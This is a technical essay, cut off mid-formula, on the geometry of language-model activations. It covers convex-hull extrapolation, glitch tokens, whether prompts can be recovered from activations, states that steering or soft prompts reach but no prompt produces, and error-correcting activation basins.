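The convex hull of a set of points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say a new sample is *interpolation* if it falls inside the hull of the existing samples and *extrapolation* if it falls outside. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside.

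Their argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. If $N$ training points and one new point come uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball, then as $d$ grows,

$$P(\text{new point in hull}) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

If we use this as a rough guide for a fixed number of dimensions, 15 trillion points are enough for about 100 dimensions, and 4,096 dimensions would require about $2^{2036}$ points.

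A point is outside the hull if, in some direction, it lies farther out than every training point. High-dimensional spaces have many directions, and most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 500 dimensions, the outermost 1 percent of the radius contains over 99 percent of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this concentration to argue that data with a high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when the new examples come from the same source as the training data.

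A low intrinsic dimension does not prevent extrapolation either. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with $d^*$, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. A circle is an extreme case, because a new point on it is outside the hull of the others no matter how many there are. If $d^*$ is at least a thousand for a language model, as the variance measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest, then nearly every new text is an extrapolation by this definition.

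The experiments on real data used images. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number vectors that a trained image classifier computes and kept a random selection of the coordinates. With 10 coordinates, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, were inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 coordinates and 1 percent with 30.

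### What the hull leaves out

Image classifiers do well on test images that nearly all lie outside the convex hull of their training data, so lying outside the hull does not make an image unfamiliar. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and call for better geometric definitions.

One possible remedy is to apply the hull definition in a smaller space. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) reports that a network's features occupy a low-dimensional latent space, where most test samples fall inside the hull. In a case with 16 latent dimensions, where some samples fell outside, hull membership did not predict the network's errors well, but distance to the training set did. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends the hull definition by arguing that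 interpolation cannot explain what a model does outside the hull. That may be true, but the definition does not distinguish a slightly unusual input from a bizarre one.

A point's distance from the convex hull is more informative than whether it lies outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which researchers measured how far each test image was from the hull of the training images for each digit. Using only these distances, they could predict the correct digit for more than 98.5 percent of the test images.

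Two alternatives use distance directly. A *density* definition counts the training activations within a chosen distance of a point, and a *manifold* definition measures how far the point is from a curve or surface fitted through natural activations. The circle of weekdays shows how the three definitions can disagree:

| Point | Convex hull | Density | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new text ending in "Monday" | almost always outside | many neighbours | close |
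| The centre of the circle | inside | hardly any neighbours | far away |
| Halfway from Monday to Tuesday on the arc | outside | few neighbours | on the curve |

The first row refers to the full activation space and the others to an idealised circle. The hull gives the wrong answer for the first two points. The fitted curve gets them right but counts the gap between Monday and Tuesday as covered, although Gupta and colleagues found separate clusters for the days and no meaning in between. Density gives the right answer for all three, and the definition of an uncovered region above is based on it. However, it requires choosing a distance measure. Park, Choe and Veitch showed that stretching the space at the output layer can leave every prediction unchanged, but stretching can also change which activations are neighbours.

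### Glitch tokens

A *glitch token* is a vocabulary item that leads a model to give answers that do not fit its input. Many glitch tokens are probably under-trained. A typical tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, and some of the merged pieces hardly ever reach the model on their own. In the vocabulary of the Chinese model Qwen3.8, for example, "rastructure" is a step in building the token "Infrastructure", which then usually replaces it. The embedding of such a piece therefore gets little training. Any prompt can still contain the piece, so it involves an uncovered region but not an unreachable state.

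*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) examined 7,895 glitch tokens and introduced a detector that searches for clusters in the embedding space, where glitch tokens tend to lie close together. *GlitchProber* (2024) uses the model's internal activations instead. The clustering shows that the density definition can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. A cluster of glitch tokens is dense if one counts vocabulary items but nearly empty if one counts how often training used them, and only the second count measures coverage.

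The other way is to test the model's behaviour. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one test on 12 to 20 percent of tokens, but this is not the share of under-trained tokens, since a model can miscount characters for other reasons. They failed the simplest test, repetition, on 7 to 10 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one test on 22,026 tokens, while the 70B version, which has the same vocabulary, did so on 15,878. Failure therefore depends on the model's abilities as well as on how often a token occurred in training.

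In one example, Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. When they inserted a space, splitting the text into two normal tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons. The knowledge was in the model, but the glitch token did not give access to it.

Their repair exploits this by replacing each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same string, leaving the text and the model unchanged. It fixed 85 percent of the glitch tokens on average. Smaller pieces make spelling and counting easier for any token, which could inflate that figure, but the repair also fixed 82 percent of the tokens that the model had failed to repeat. Splitting the tokens into single characters fixed at most 54 percent, so the choice of pieces matters. Across question answering, copying and code completion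 with glitch tokens in the input, the repair raised average accuracy from 45 to 68 percent.

The tests were limited to repeating a string and answering a question about it, but they show that poor coverage of an input can cause errors on a subject the model knows. These uncovered regions held no hidden knowledge, and the models performed better when the repair avoided them. Newer models still have the problem, as Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

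### Hallucination and sparse regions

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. A popular explanation is that the model fills gaps in sparse regions of its space with something plausible. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) says that hallucinations arise when a query reaches low-density regions and the model interpolates across them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that common patterns in the training data act as shortcuts that can take the model's inference through regions with little training support.

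Glitch tokens show that poor coverage can cause false output, but the claim about hallucination is that false output indicates poor coverage. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, summarised by Osman and colleagues, which found that activations had a higher local intrinsic dimension around hallucinated answers than around correct ones. Dimension doesn't measure density, since a region can have many dimensions and many training texts, or few of both. Osman and colleagues also found that vocabulary alone can reverse such comparisons, so the false answers may simply contain more varied words.

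Other work finds signs of hallucination elsewhere. *HalluSAE* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare hallucinated and factual answers and attributed most of the difference to a few strongly active features. This fits poorly with the idea that models hallucinate when their internal states fall in empty regions, although inputs in a sparse region could also activate the wrong features. *CrossHallu* (2026) looked at output probabilities and found that the signs of hallucination varied between models and between English and Arabic. It measured the model's uncertainty about the next word, which can be high even in a well-covered region if many continuations are reasonable.

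There is also a theoretical reason why hallucination need not involve sparse regions. *Innovation* (2026) considers statements that do not follow from the facts in the training data. Let $U$ be the set of these statements, and assume that on average at most $K$ of them are true and that each is equally likely to be true. If a model gives any of them a nonzero probability, then with probability at least

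$$1 - \frac{K}{|U|}$$

it also gives a nonzero probability to a falsehood. With a million such statements and at most a thousand truths, that is 99.9 percent. The theorem does not say how often the model will state the falsehood, and it makes no reference to geometry. A model that has to complete "was born in" for an obscure person may have an activation very similar to those from thousands of training biographies. The region is dense, but the fact is missing.

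None of these results compares the density of training activations around true and false answers. A direct test would make this comparison using questions of the same kind, with similar wording and equally common names, and then check whether low density predicts errors better than the model's uncertainty.

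## Which internal states a prompt can produce

Whether a prompt can produce a given activation is a separate question from whether training covered the region around that activation. The first depends on how the model maps prompts to activations. For a fixed model and layer, let $F(s)$ be the activation at the last token of the prompt $s$. This definition also covers earlier positions, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The activation at the tenth token of a long text is therefore $F$ applied to the first ten tokens.

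The map $F$ is *injective* if different prompts always have different activations, and *surjective* if every vector is the activation of some prompt. In exact arithmetic, a language model's $F$ is almost certainly injective and certainly not surjective. Real models round their numbers, which complicates both statements.

### Different prompts, different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in exact arithmetic, the probability that different prompts produce the same activation is zero. This holds even though several operations in a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for instance, loses the length of a vector, and attention averages over many positions.

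The proof takes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and considers the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = |F_\theta(s) - F_\theta(s')|^2$$

The prompts collide wherever $h$ is zero. The operations of a typical transformer are all *real-analytic*, meaning that they equal their Taylor series around every point, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume. For example, a polynomial of degree five has at most five roots, so a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being one of them.

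One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, one can switch off all the layers, which leaves only the token embedding plus a position vector, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the last position. The weights at which these two prompts collide therefore have measure zero. Because only finitely many pairs of prompts exist up to a given length, the weights that cause any collision also have measure zero, and a random initialisation almost surely avoids them.

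Training for any finite number of steps almost surely does not move the weights into a collision. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic function of the weights. Except on a set of measure zero, it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it into something without volume.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer and notes that it does not cover some common training practices, such as clipping and low-precision updates. The theorem also does not strictly rule out collisions in actual models, because a computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, and every finite set has measure zero. It still gives a good reason to expect no collisions, and experiments can check for them.

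Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia, other text collections and computer code, which makes about 5 billion pairs. They counted two prompts as a collision if their activations were within 0.000001 of each other, and found none in any of six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every vocabulary token to each. In Google's Gemma 3 1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

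Both experiments started from ordinary text and code. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) showed that repetitive prompts can produce activations that are much closer together. The paper proves that if information about position fades with distance, repeating the last token once more changes the activations less and less as the prompt grows. In Gemma 7B, the activations for a string of about 50 ones and the same string with an extra one differed by little more than the rounding error. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task, adding commas after every third digit kept the activations apart. A model that is injective in theory can therefore still fail to distinguish two prompts in practice.

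When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 4 bits per number, a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the *weights*, which changes the function the model computes without restricting the activations to a coarse grid.

### Recovering a prompt

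If no two prompts share an activation, each activation determines its prompt. Finding that prompt by trying every possibility would be hopeless, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this by using the activations at *all* positions of one layer:

1. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token. Run the model on one vocabulary item after another until the result matches the recorded activation.
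2. Keep that token. The activation at the second position now depends on only one unknown token, so add candidates after the first token until one matches.
3. Repeat this for each later position, always keeping the tokens already recovered.

This takes at most one run for each vocabulary item at each position, or a million runs for the 20-token text. SipIt also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, which reduced the average time on GPT-2 Small from 65 minutes to 28 seconds. The algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including those made of random tokens. It tolerates errors in the recorded activations smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

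Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone. They conclude from injectivity that information about the input must still be present when a probe fails to find it. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the information may be in decimal places that no later layer responds to, so injectivity is weak evidence that a model can use it.

### Vectors that no prompt produces

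Injectivity means that different prompts produce different activations, but it doesn't determine which vectors no prompt can produce. In exact arithmetic, almost every vector is unreachable, because the set of possible prompts is countable and a countable set of activations has zero volume.

A steering vector needs a separate argument because it is not random. Researchers often compute it by averaging the model's activations on texts with some property and subtracting the average for texts without it, so it depends on the same weights as the activations it changes. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that adding the vector to one prompt's activation has probability zero of producing another prompt's activation. They use the method of Nikolaou and colleagues, with $h$ replaced by the squared distance between a steered activation and a natural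 one. To show that this distance is nonzero for at least some weights, they assume that the texts used to compute the steering vector vary in length and wording.

Some steering vectors do lead to a reachable state. For example, adding $F(s') - F(s)$ to the activation of $s$ gives exactly the activation of $s'$. But Mishra and colleagues proved that the steered run then almost surely departs from the natural run of $s'$ at the next token. An intervention can therefore produce a reachable vector at one position while the whole sequence of activations remains unreachable.

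The researchers also tested SipIt on steered activations from three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, using two kinds of steering vector and ten prompts for each. Processing several inputs together causes small numerical differences, so they counted a token as a match if its activation was about ten times closer to the target activation than that of the next best token. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt because no candidate was close.

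When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small deviations. This remained true under stronger steering. In these tests, steering moved the activations away from all the candidates without moving them closer to those of a different text. A version of Llama with 4-bit rounding gave similar results.

The failure at the first token is limited evidence because the first position has only as many natural activations as the vocabulary has items, about 128,000 for Llama, and most reachable states occur later in a text. SipIt assumes that the unknown prompt has the same length as the original, so it would miss a longer prompt with a matching activation at a later position. Mishra and colleagues also tried placing example dialogues before a prompt, which moved its activations farther from the steered ones. But this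 tests only one kind of longer prompt, and they acknowledge that an exhaustive search is impossible.

### Tolerance

The theorems count a state as reachable only if a prompt produces it exactly, so even a random shift far too small to affect the model's output makes a state unreachable. A more useful definition would call a vector unreachable *within a tolerance* $\epsilon$ if no prompt produces an activation within distance $\epsilon$ of it. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether steered activations meet that definition.

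Some vectors certainly do. Each part of a layer normalises its input before computing anything, so there is a limit $M_\ell$ to the length of the vector it can add to the residual stream. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, use this fact in a proof discussed below. It implies that every natural activation satisfies

$$|F(s)| \le \max_w |e_w| + \sum_\ell M_\ell$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, including any vector for its position, and the sum runs over all the parts. Vectors much longer than this are unreachable by a wide margin. Strong enough steering will produce them, but such states are so extreme that their existence is not very informative.

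Within the limit, the number of prompts restricts how much of the space they can cover. Covering a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions with balls of radius $\epsilon$ takes at least $(R/\epsilon)^d$ of them. With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of one tenth of the radius, that is $10^{4096}$. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, like that of Llama 3, there are that many prompts only at a length of about 800 tokens, so shorter prompts must leave most of the ball uncovered. For longer prompts, the count alone does not determine whether they cover the ball. Natural activations cluster and seem to vary along relatively few dimensions, so additional prompts may mostly produce activations near those from earlier prompts.

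### Finite precision

Rounding changes the argument more fundamentally, because a computer can represent only a finite number of vectors. If an activation consists of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, there are at most

$$2^{16 \times 4096} = 2^{65{,}536}$$

different activations. (The true number is slightly smaller, since some bit patterns stand for infinity or for no number at all.) Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 16.97 bits, so there are $2^{16.97n}$ prompts of length $n$. The prompts outnumber the vectors once

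$$n > \frac{65{,}536}{16.97} \approx 3{,}860$$

Beyond that length, some prompts must share an activation at the last position, so the map from prompts to activations can't be exactly injective, whatever the weights are. At 128,000 tokens, there are on average more than $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ prompts for every possible vector.

This does not contradict the experiments, because they covered only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Nearly all sequences of 3,860 random tokens are gibberish, and the calculation does not identify any that collide. If a sensible text leaves about eight plausible choices at each token, or 3 bits, sensible texts outnumber the vectors only once they reach about 22,000 tokens. The calculation also does not affect SipIt, which uses the activations at all positions. Each new token adds about 17 bits to the prompt but up to 65,536 bits to the record of activations.

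Finite precision also weakens the argument that almost every vector is unreachable, because that argument compares a list of prompts with a continuous space, and the space is no longer continuous. Prompts of 1,000 tokens can still reach at most one vector in $2^{48{,}000}$. Above 3,860 tokens, there are enough prompts to reach every vector, but some vectors remain unreachable because 16-bit formats can represent vectors far longer than any the model computes. How many vectors within the limit on vector length are unreachable depends on the model and would have to be measured.

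### Soft prompts

A *soft prompt* is a sequence of vectors that researchers insert where the model would normally receive token embeddings. They train the vectors by gradient descent to improve performance on a task, without changing the model's weights. The vectors need not match any token's embedding, so they can produce activations that no text produces.

If all the input vectors are free, every activation is reachable. Jiang and Haghtalab prove this for transformers that normalise the input to each part of a layer, as most current ones do. Such a part has the form $g(x) = x + f(N(x))$, where $N$ is the normalisation. To obtain a chosen output $y$, one needs an input $x$ for which

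$$x = y - f(N(x))$$

Because $f(N(x))$ has limited length, the right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of $y$. It therefore maps any sufficiently large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves some point in place, and that point is the required $x$. The same argument works for whole sequences of vectors and can be repeated layer by layer. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that it does not apply to prompts made of tokens.

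A soft prompt in front of an ordinary text is an intermediate case, because the embeddings of the text stay fixed. Mishra and colleagues trained up to 15 soft tokens to reproduce the output of a steered model, but could not. The optimisation may have missed a solution, and their theorem does not cover soft prompts.

Soft prompts, which are learned vectors instead of words, give more control than ordinary prompts do. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks ordinary prompts lowest in expressive power, learned vectors at the input higher, and learned vectors at every layer highest. In its experiments, performance dropped considerably when only the input vectors were trainable. According to *Progressive Cramming* (2026), however, earlier work found that soft prompts at the input alone approach the performance of full retraining as models grow. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021)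 reports that soft prompts add less than 0.01 percent to the parameter count of models with over a billion parameters.

Even with access to more states, a model cannot do everything. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to predict coin flips, where every bias of the coin was equally likely. After $a$ heads and $b$ tails, an ideal predictor gives each bias $p$ a weight proportional to $p^a(1-p)^b$. This function has a single peak, so no series of flips can make the predictor rule out every bias except 20 and 80 percent heads. Soft prompts consistently improved the trained model's predictions, but they could not fully adapt it to a mixture of two coins. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) informally gives the general condition that a new task must not be too different from those in pretraining, because the weights have to contain the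 circuits needed to solve it.

### Models that feed their own vectors back

When a model writes out its reasoning, it turns each final activation into a token and takes that token as its next input. With the numbers used above, this reduces at most 65,536 bits to about 17. *Continuous latent reasoning* skips the token and passes the activation on directly. In Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the last layer's normalised activation becomes the next input vector. Training begins with written reasoning and replaces more of its steps with these *latent thoughts* at each stage, and only the final answer has to be text.

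Choosing a token commits the model to one continuation, whereas a vector could represent several at once. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut's developers compare this to a search that follows several paths in parallel. Soft Thinking, a related method described in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), explicitly combines tokens by averaging their embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times that of "right". These inputs always lie in the convex hull of the token embeddings. Coconut's inputs can lie outside it, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found them far from the token embeddings.

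Feeding vectors back into a model gives it different states. But if the process is deterministic, each prompt still leads to one sequence of latent thoughts, so the possible states can still be listed and almost every vector remains unreachable.

Researchers disagree on whether the additional states make models more capable. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) concludes that feeding activations back into the model can improve reasoning. The content of the vectors may not be responsible for better answers, because each latent thought also gives the model another pass through its layers, and the training changes its weights. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* concludes from steering experiments that Coconut's latent thoughts mostly serve as placeholders, and suggests that some of the gains come from shortcuts in the data. In a study of chess, *The Weight of Silence* attributes performance more to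 the model's weights than to its latent scratchpad. These results concern particular training methods, so another method might make better use of vectors that no text produces.

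## What a model does with vectors that no text produces

Mishra and colleagues proved that steering usually puts a model in a state that no prompt can produce, yet a steered model often keeps producing fluent text. Its later layers must therefore tolerate some such vectors. Researchers test how much these layers tolerate by changing an activation by a controlled amount and following the effect through the rest of the network.

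### Stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 toward random directions while keeping their length fixed. When they started from a natural activation, the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about two thirds of its length. They found no such plateau when they started from vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

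In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts and inserted $A + \alpha(B - A)$ after the first layer, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended with "in" instead of "very". The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped partway through and stayed close to that of the second. When the two prompts differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate *stable regions* with a sharp boundary between them, while similar prompts share a region. Across 1,000 random pairs of prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and it was absent in untrained models.

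In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary, though some pairs of prompts produced no plateau. When they held the output of the feed-forward parts constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the output of attention constant made little difference. The plateaus that Gupta and colleagues found around the days of the week fit this layer-by-layer flattening, since they intervened at layer 2, with many layers still to come.

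### Error correction

Superposition is one possible explanation for plateaus. Interference between features could accumulate if every layer passed it on, and a layer that ignores small deviations would prevent this. But the layer still has to respond to real features, so the model should be more sensitive to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of several.

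Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models. They took two candidate feature directions, such as wealth and gender, and rotated activations toward each of them and toward mixtures with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. In each case they recorded the angle at which a late layer's activation had changed by more than a threshold. With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ as the angles for the pure directions and $\alpha$ as the angle for a mixture, they fitted the exponent $p$ in

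$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, mixtures are as effective as pure directions, after allowing for the sensitivity of each direction. If $p$ is larger, mixtures need a bigger push. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture requires $\sin\alpha$ to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as for either direction alone.

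The median exponent was 2.30 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", 2.19 for sparse autoencoder directions and 2.02 for random ones. An exponent of 2.30 corresponds to a push only 5 percent bigger, so the preference for feature directions is consistent but small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the real preference is stronger than measured because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. This supports their argument, but the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so the result doesn't establish how large the preference is in a language model.

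They also acknowledge that plateaus may have nothing to do with individual features. Training could have made the model robust in a more general way, or the layers could be moving vectors back to a curved surface where natural activations lie. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so the exponent cannot yet be used to discover unlabelled features.

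### Natural and synthetic activations

A plateau around a natural activation could mean only that models tolerate any vector with ordinary statistics. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares natural activations from recent Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to synthetic ones that share some of their statistics.

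Their main tool is a circular probe. For an activation $x$ and a perpendicular direction $u$ of length 1, they consider the circle

$$\gamma(\theta) = |x|\left(\frac{x}{|x|}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right)$$

The circle passes through $x$ at 0 degrees and $-x$ at 180 degrees, and all its points are as long as $x$. They send the whole circle through a block $f$ of one or more layers and calculate two quantities at every angle:

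$$\text{norm growth} = \frac{|f(\gamma(\theta))|}{|\gamma(\theta)|}, \qquad \text{speed} = \left|\frac{d}{d\theta} f(\gamma(\theta))\right|$$

Norm growth measures how much the block lengthens a vector. Speed is an expansion rate: it measures how far the output moves for a small change of angle, so neighbouring directions end up close together where speed is low and spread apart where it is high. A *basin* is a range of angles over which one of these quantities is lower than at the surrounding angles. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed basins "attracting", though a low speed relative to other angles does not by itself prove that vectors converge.

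They made three kinds of synthetic vector:

- *Norm-matched* vectors have random directions, with lengths distributed like those of natural activations.
- *Shuffled* vectors take each coordinate from a randomly chosen natural activation. This preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but breaks the correlations between them.
- *Gaussian* vectors come from a normal distribution with the same mean and the same correlations as the natural activations.

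Natural activations lie in a basin of modest norm growth, often on a small peak inside it. Norm-matched vectors lie outside the basin. Shuffled and Gaussian vectors lie inside it but lack the peak, and at many layers they even shrink. A layer adds an update $\Delta$ to a vector $x$, and since

$$|x + \Delta|^2 = |x|^2 + 2\,x\cdot\Delta + |\Delta|^2$$

the result is shorter than $x$ only if $x \cdot \Delta$ is below $-|\Delta|^2/2$. A random update would be nearly perpendicular to $x$ and would lengthen it. For these synthetic vectors, then, the layers systematically add something that points against the vector.

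Norm growth alone can separate natural from Gaussian activations at some layers. Finlayson and colleagues report the separation as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has higher norm growth than a randomly chosen Gaussian one. Guessing would give 0.5. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. Other layers did worse, such as layer 4 of Qwen (0.621) and layer 31 of Llama (0.555). The model responds differently to the two sets of activations even though they have the same mean and correlations, so natural activations must have finer structure that the layers depend on. Clusters and curves like those for the days of the week are plausible candidates.

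Speed around a single vector did not distinguish natural activations from synthetic vectors, but speed along circles drawn through two vectors did. Between two natural activations there is usually a range of high speed, a *barrier*, so each activation has its own basin. Two synthetic vectors generally share one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic vector. In visualisations, the basins of natural activations cluster in one half of the sphere.

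Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic vectors at one layer and followed them through later layers, where their norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations. In Llama, a norm-matched vector moved into a norm-growth basin almost immediately, and a shuffled vector eventually moved onto a peak like the one where natural activations lie. They interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. It is good evidence that the model begins to process these vectors more normally, but norm growth is a single number, so two vectors can have the same norm growth and still represent very different things.

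The shuffled and Gaussian vectors of Finlayson and colleagues lie in low-speed basins, which does not fit some of the earlier work. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built vectors by adding sparse autoencoder directions and found that these lacked the plateaus of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateaus around random vectors either. One possible reason for the difference is that the GPT-2 experiments measured the effect over nearly the whole network, while the speed profiles cover one or a few layers, and plateaus sharpen with every layer. The synthetic vectors also differed. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

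A second disagreement concerns plateaus in Google's Gemma models. Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as the exception among the models they examined, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B by rotating activations instead of interpolating between prompts. Heimersheim has also become less confident in a 2024 finding that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to changes toward other real activations, because a later study suggested that the directions used for comparison explained much of the difference.

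### Steering from English to Chinese

If natural activations lie in separate basins, steering may work by moving an activation from one basin to another. To test this, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the layer 16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B separately for English and Chinese Wikipedia articles. Adding the difference between the two averages to an English activation often makes the model continue in Chinese.

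They also added a direction toward Greek and mapped the speed over both directions at once. Each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest. When they moved along the circle from English toward Chinese, the most probable next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second.

Steering with a fixed strength can leave an activation short of the Chinese basin or push it past the basin. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a separate strength for each activation, one that moved it to the point where the speed in the neighbouring basin was lowest. They compared this method with the plain difference vector, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and the best strength for each activation, found by trying many. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most probable token was Chinese or belonged to another script. In the remaining cases, it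 was punctuation or another neutral token.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other script | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Lowest speed | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each activation | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Aiming for the lowest speed beat the tuned strength by one to three percentage points without any tuning. This supports the idea that basins affect what the model writes, but using the best strength for each activation did considerably better, so the bottom of a basin is often not the ideal target. The experiment also suggests that steering can work even though it produces unreachable states, if those states land in the same basin as the activations of Chinese text.

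### A generative model of activations

Basins are one way to describe natural activations, based on what the layers do to them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network to produce new vectors that resemble natural activations. This network is a *diffusion model*, the type used in many image generators. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and repeated the procedure for a Llama model with 8 billion.

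Training mixes an activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network $\hat u$ sees only the mixture and $t$, and learns to predict the difference between noise and activation by minimising

$$\left|\hat u(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\right|^2$$

To generate a vector, the researchers start from pure noise at $t = 1$ and repeatedly take a small step to a lower value $t'$:

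$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t' - t)\,\hat u(z_t, t)$$

Because $t' - t$ is negative, each step removes some of the predicted noise. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method does not assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions.

For the smaller Llama model, the loss followed the scaling law

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Sixty times as much computation halves the distance to 0.52. The loss cannot reach zero even for a perfect network, because a noisy mixture does not fully reveal which activation it came from.

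Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated vectors with 50,000 real activations using the *Fréchet distance*, which depends on the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$|\mu_1 - \mu_2|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

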